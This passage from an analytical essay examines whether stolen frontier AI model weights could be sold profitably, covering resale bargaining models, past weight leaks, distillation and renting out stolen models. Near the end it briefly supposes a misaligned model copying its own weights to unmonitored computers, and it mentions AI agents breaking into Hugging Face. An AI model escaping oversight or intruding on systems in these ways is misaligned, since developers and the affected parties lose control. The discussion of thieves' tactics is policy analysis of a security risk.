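The T-Mobile purchase might have stayed secret if prosecutors hadn't charged Coelho. The hired firm had posed as an ordinary customer, and SubVirt had no reason to publicise a promise he may have broken. Other victims may have bought their data back without anyone reporting it. Private organisations have so often asked whether this is legal that the US Department of Justice issued guidance on gathering intelligence from criminal forums and trying to buy data there.

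The public cases could make exclusive sales look less reliable than they are. Suppose that in 100 exclusive sales, 80 sellers keep their promise and 20 break it. If half of the broken promises become public but only one of the successful sales does, outsiders will see ten failures and one success, and might conclude that exclusive sales almost never work. These figures are invented, and there is no good way to estimate the real ones.

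How much we can learn from a case depends partly on how it became public. CD Projekt's sale looks like a failure because the data surfaced later. If the data had stayed hidden, outsiders couldn't have told a successful sale from an invented buyer. LockBit's servers are better evidence about broken promises because police seized them while investigating the whole gang, not because a victim had found a second copy. The T-Mobile purchase is also better evidence, because it came to light through a case against the forum's administrator.

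Observers can see a public advertisement before they know whether the seller will find a buyer or keep his promise, so an offer doesn't have to fail to enter the record. But public advertisements have a different bias, because a thief with a trusted customer has no need to advertise. Williams sold exploits to Operation Zero under private contracts, while the Shadow Brokers asked anyone to send money. If the best offers go to private customers first, public listings will overrepresent files and sellers that careful buyers have already turned down.

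Even when an exclusive sale seems to have succeeded, a second buyer who doesn't openly use the file is hard to detect. Symantec could connect Knight's code to RansomHub because RansomHub used it in attacks. If a second buyer had only studied the code or kept it for later, Symantec would have had no attacks to examine.

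## What the evidence implies for stolen frontier weights

None of the files in those cases is known to have contained a frontier model's weights. By the autumn of 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a sale of such a file, exclusive or not, so any judgement about how a sale would go must rest on theory and on what happened with other stolen goods.

### The record of theft

Confirmed thefts of weights are rare too, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The report covers letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, sent at the end of September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them about every known attempt by China or another hostile party to obtain their weights illegally.

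Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, described three thefts from AI companies to the US Senate in April (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). An intruder read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee copied confidential files that dealt largely with the company's AI chips, and hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. None of these thefts involved weights, but the Mercor haul was more than twice the size of Kimi K3. Toner thinks the weights file of a leading model is probably several terabytes, and that stealing it would be difficult but possible.

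The Mistral archive came closest to a public offer of stolen frontier weights, but TechRadar described it as code for training and delivering models, and it was far too small to hold a large model's weights.

We shouldn't infer too much from this silence. A developer whose weights are stolen still has them, so it may not notice the theft, or may prefer not to disclose it. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that Banks and Senator Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies in April whether they had a policy of telling the government about stolen weights. The senators evidently couldn't assume they would hear of a theft. A private sale to a government would probably leave no public trace. An open market would be harder to hide, because many researchers and journalists watch the forums where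 sellers advertise.

### Three leaks that cost nothing to download

Model weights have leaked before, and each time the file spread for free. In October 2022, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a service that generates stories and pictures. Its image models were soon available to anyone through a file-sharing network.

In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. He added that the copy carried a watermark, but people had already downloaded it.

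Only the NovelAI leak began with a break-in. Meta and Mistral had handed out copies, and in each case one recipient made the weights public. A thief who sells to several buyers runs the same risk with each one.

These leaks are weaker evidence of what a thief would do with a file worth tens of millions of dollars. Meta was already giving LLaMA away to researchers, and Miqu was out of date, so the people who leaked them gave up little or no money. Nobody is known to have tried to sell any of the three before leaking it.

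### How weights differ from other stolen goods

The trades in exploits, network access and databases are the best comparison, but weights differ from each of these goods in ways that affect the price.

| Stolen good | What ends its use | What a second user does to the first | How a buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit | A patch | Makes discovery more likely | Try it on a test device |
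| Network access | The victim finds the intruder and closes the way in | May alert the victim | Log in |
| Customer database | Passwords change, other details age slowly | Uses up passwords, but does little harm to a spy | Look at a sample |
| Model weights | Better or equally good free models appear | Nothing directly, unless they compete | Ask the model questions, then run the file |

Since no patch can disable stolen weights, the exclusivity premium should be lower than for exploits unless the buyer competes with other holders.

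Even so, a second holder can cause trouble by offering the model to the public. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee calls hastily written, suggests one way a developer could recognise its stolen model. During training, the developer teaches the model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase. It can then type the phrase into a suspicious new service and see whether it gets that answer. This would confirm the theft, and investigators might then look for other holders. But every copy responds to the phrase in the same way, so the test can't identify who passed on the file. It also can't find a copy that someone uses only on their own computers.

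Weights are easier to test than most stolen files. If the developer hasn't released the model, a seller can't fake a test by relaying the buyer's questions to the developer's paid service, though he might pass off some other good model as the secret one. After delivery, the buyer can run the file himself and compare its answers with those from the developer's service, if there is one. An escrow agent could hold the money until the buyer has checked the file.

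### Who could run the file

Most people who buy stolen passwords have no use for several terabytes of weights. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has roughly two terabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3. The models Toner describes might need two or more of these servers. A government or a large company can afford to buy them, and smaller buyers can rent them.

LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes criminal and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that a Chinese espionage group was behind one such case. The cost of hardware therefore limits the market less than it first seems, though a very large model needs scarce servers, whose owners are likely to notice the load.

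A small number of buyers has two opposite effects on the thief's income. If there is only one serious buyer, resale hardly matters, because the thief has no other customers for that buyer to take. If there are four or five, they may be governments or AI companies that can easily find one another, and the price of a second copy could fall quickly. Resale would reduce the thief's income less if only the thief knew who all the buyers were.

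### How soon free models catch up

A buyer should pay only for the stolen model's advantage over the best model available legally. Developers publish strong models for free, so that advantage shrinks over time.

Researchers at Positive Technologies and ITMO University, whose study Kommersant covered, estimate that published models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months. Older estimates of the general lag were shorter. Epoch AI put it at about three months on average in October 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute cited four to eight months that December. These figures measure different abilities, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

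The lag also varies by task. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says that Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the developer's own comparison is accurate, a buyer who wanted a model only for that work would have had no reason to pay for a stolen copy of either model.

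Criminals who mainly want a model without restrictions can also use an open-weight model for free. They can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Legitimate users sometimes need this freedom too. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models in their investigation because the safeguards on Anthropic's models had blocked some of the work. Stolen frontier weights would offer the same freedom, so a buyer would be paying for their greater ability.

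A rival developer can also learn from a closed model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect answers this way, in over 16 million exchanges. Toner explains that distillation can't reproduce a whole model, but it can shorten or replace some stages of building one.

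Sources disagree about how well distillation substitutes for stolen weights. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner had told the Senate in April that the public evidence didn't settle how much distillation helped, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. If the committee is right, the most obvious foreign buyers can already get much of what they want through ordinary accounts. On Toner's view, stolen weights would still give them something they can't easily get otherwise.

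Free models will keep reducing the value of stolen ones only as long as somebody publishes them. The committee describes China's open-weight releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the companies releasing them have started making money from it. Those companies might later decide to keep their best models private. Governments could also restrict publication, though more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged them not to in a July letter. A restriction would make stolen weights hold their value for longer.

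### Five buyers and a $20 million file

The bargaining model gives a rough idea of the sums involved. In an invented example, five buyers each value the stolen weights at $20 million, and every bargain splits the gain evenly. If nobody can resell, each buyer pays $10 million and the thief earns $50 million.

If the buyers can resell freely and trade quickly, the proof by Ali and colleagues implies that the thief can earn at most $10 million in total. The first buyer pays that amount, and later copies sell for almost nothing. The thief could earn more only through advance payments, but few people would send millions of dollars to an anonymous thief.

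Now suppose that the model's value halves every four months because others catch up, and that any two people get a chance to trade once every two months on average. A buyer who waits for a cheaper copy would then get a less valuable one, with 42% of the value left after five months and 11% after thirteen.

The friction formula gives a price when there are only two buyers and one already has the file. If the file's value halves every four months, the equivalent discount rate r is 0.173 a month, and one meeting every two months makes λ 0.5. The second buyer pays r/(2r+λ), or about 20.5% of the file's value, which is about $4.1 million if the file is still worth $20 million to him.

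Ali and colleagues keep the file's value constant and discount only for impatience, so treating the loss of value as a discount rate extends their model. The extension is exact if the file loses the same percentage of its value each month for everyone, because everyone's future gains then shrink at the same rate. It also covers a file that keeps its full value until someone unexpectedly publishes an equally good model, if publication is equally likely in any month. In that case, the same discount rate corresponds to an average wait of 5.8 months before publication. The formula no longer applies if everyone knows the publication date in advance.

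With five buyers, the price also depends on how many of them are still waiting. The next table shows solutions to the model's equations for a market in which every meeting between a holder and a buyer ends in a sale. These figures don't appear in the paper.

| Copy sold | Share of the file's value at that time | Price if the file is still worth $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | $6.8 million |
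| Second | 16% | $3.1 million |
| Third | 11% | $2.2 million |
| Fourth | 9% | $1.8 million |
| Fifth | 7% | $1.5 million |

The second copy costs less here than in the market with two buyers, because buyers who wait can expect more sellers later. The thief makes some of the later sales himself but loses others to customers who resell the file. He can expect to make about $9 million in all, measured from the day he starts looking for buyers.

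Without resale, the seller could expect about $37 million, which is less than $50 million because the file loses value while he waits to meet each buyer. Resale therefore costs him about three quarters of his income, even when trade is slow enough to keep later copies from becoming almost free.

None of these buyers cares whether the others have the file. Suppose one did, and paid to be the only buyer, with no intention of reselling. The other four could still get the file only from the thief. If they could resell it quickly among themselves, he could earn up to another $10 million by secretly selling to them. If they wouldn't resell it either, he could earn $40 million. The first buyer would have to trust him to turn down that much money even though she had no way of catching him.

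### Renting out the model instead

A thief can avoid creating competitors by keeping the file and selling the model's answers. Customers could train their own models on those answers, but this would reproduce only part of what the stolen model can do.

Running a stolen model costs money every month, while customers will pay less for it as free models improve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thief spends $200,000 a month on servers and has ten customers who each pay $50,000 a month at first. If the price they will pay halves every four months, his income no longer covers his costs after a little over five months. By then he has made about $670,000. If he needs two months to set up the service, he makes only about $230,000. Any thief who has fixed costs and rents out an ageing model has to start quickly.

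Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips and couldn't match OpenAI's economies of scale. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that performs very well for its price, but he expects that the developer would then release its own best model and undercut the thief. A thief would also have to compete with people who sell discounted access through stolen accounts and don't pay to run the model.

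He could reduce his costs by using hijacked computers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs looking for usable models or trying stolen keys. One attack tool sent it full instructions for finding and breaking into new targets. Symantec noted that "running a model always costs someone money", and in such cases the victim pays.

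However, the tool was looking for models that were already running. A thief with his own stolen weights would need to install several terabytes on someone else's expensive servers and keep them running without the owner noticing. His customers' service would be interrupted whenever he lost a server.

A public service would also expose him. The developer could try its secret phrase on the service, and investigators could look for the people behind the servers and the payments. He would be safer with a few customers he knew, perhaps people whose requests the developer's own service would refuse. They might pay more than ordinary users, but they would probably be too few to share the cost of the hardware.

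### Fewer thefts for profit, more copies from each

If buyers won't pay for exclusivity and later copies are cheap, stealing weights to sell them becomes less attractive. If an attack costs $15 million in staff, tools and bribes, a thief would profit from selling the file for $50 million but lose money if it brought in only $10 million.

Weak exclusivity gives less protection against someone who already has access to the file. Peter Williams needed only his own login and a portable drive to steal Trenchant's exploits, for which he received $1.3 million. An AI company's employee might hope for $10 million and would also need to spend little on the theft. The main deterrent for him is the risk of prison, which weak exclusivity does not increase.

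The low price that discourages thieves also lets more people buy. In the five-buyer example, the last copy costs $1.5 million, and at faster trading speeds it would cost almost nothing. A group that could never raise $10 million might be able to afford a copy a few months later. By then the model would have a smaller lead over free alternatives, but it would be as capable as on the day it was stolen.

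Weak exclusivity may also lead thieves to release the weights for free. The file loses value each month that a thief can't find a buyer at his price. With the same four-month halving time, a model worth $20 million to a buyer is worth $2.5 million after a year, so the longer the thief waits, the less he gives up by publishing it. The thieves who took Electronic Arts' source code published it when they couldn't find a buyer.

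A thief may earn more by threatening to publish the weights than by selling them, because a developer that spent billions on research could lose more from publication than any buyer would gain from a copy. Like T-Mobile, the developer could pay for deletion but couldn't verify it.

Whether weak exclusivity makes the world safer depends on how many thefts it prevents. In an invented example, reliable exclusivity leads to four thefts in ten years, each leaving the file with a thief and one buyer, so eight outsiders end up with frontier weights. If exclusivity were unreliable and there were only one theft, but the thief sold to five buyers, six outsiders would have them. But if that thief published the file, anyone could have it. There is no record from which to estimate the real numbers.

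The danger also depends on who holds the weights, not only on how many do. Khanna's letters describe two dangers: a hostile non-state group could use an advanced model to endanger humanity, and China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one. Free release makes the first danger much worse, but the second requires only that China get one copy.

### Thieves who don't need a buyer

A state that steals weights for its own use doesn't depend on the market. Toner points out that the state would avoid the work and expense of training, and could also modify the model and build on it.

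Banerjee thinks such a state would learn little about how to build the next model, because weights reveal little beyond the architecture. He thinks it would gain more by removing the safeguards and using the model for surveillance or weapons development. A lagging country could also gain a great deal by stealing a model that the developer still used only internally, if that model greatly sped up AI research. His example is a model that makes research five times as fast.

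Banerjee also considers sales between states. He thinks a government might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights are worth that much when published models are only a couple of months behind and the buyer would learn little from the weights. Toner calls weights the "crown jewels" of the companies that make them. The two views are compatible because she is describing what it takes to make the weights, while he is asking what a buyer would gain over the free alternatives. Even Banerjee sees considerable value in an unreleased model that speeds up research.

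Two other motives on his list don't involve a sale either. Activists might publish a model because they believe everyone should have it. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, might copy its own weights to computers the developer doesn't monitor. Banks and Grassley asked the companies about that possibility too.

Making stolen weights harder to sell would do little to stop any of these thefts. It might help a government that wants the weights for itself, because a freelance thief with few other customers would accept less money. A government that employs the thief can also prevent a repeat sale more easily than an ordinary buyer can, because it knows who he is and can punish him.

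A state that wants an advantage over its rivals has good reason not to resell, like a buyer who earns more by keeping the file to herself. Banerjee adds that publishing the model would harm the state diplomatically because it would reveal the theft. So theft by a state may leave fewer copies in circulation than a criminal sale would. But the state has to guard its copy against other thieves, which the US National Security Agency failed to do with the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers gave away.
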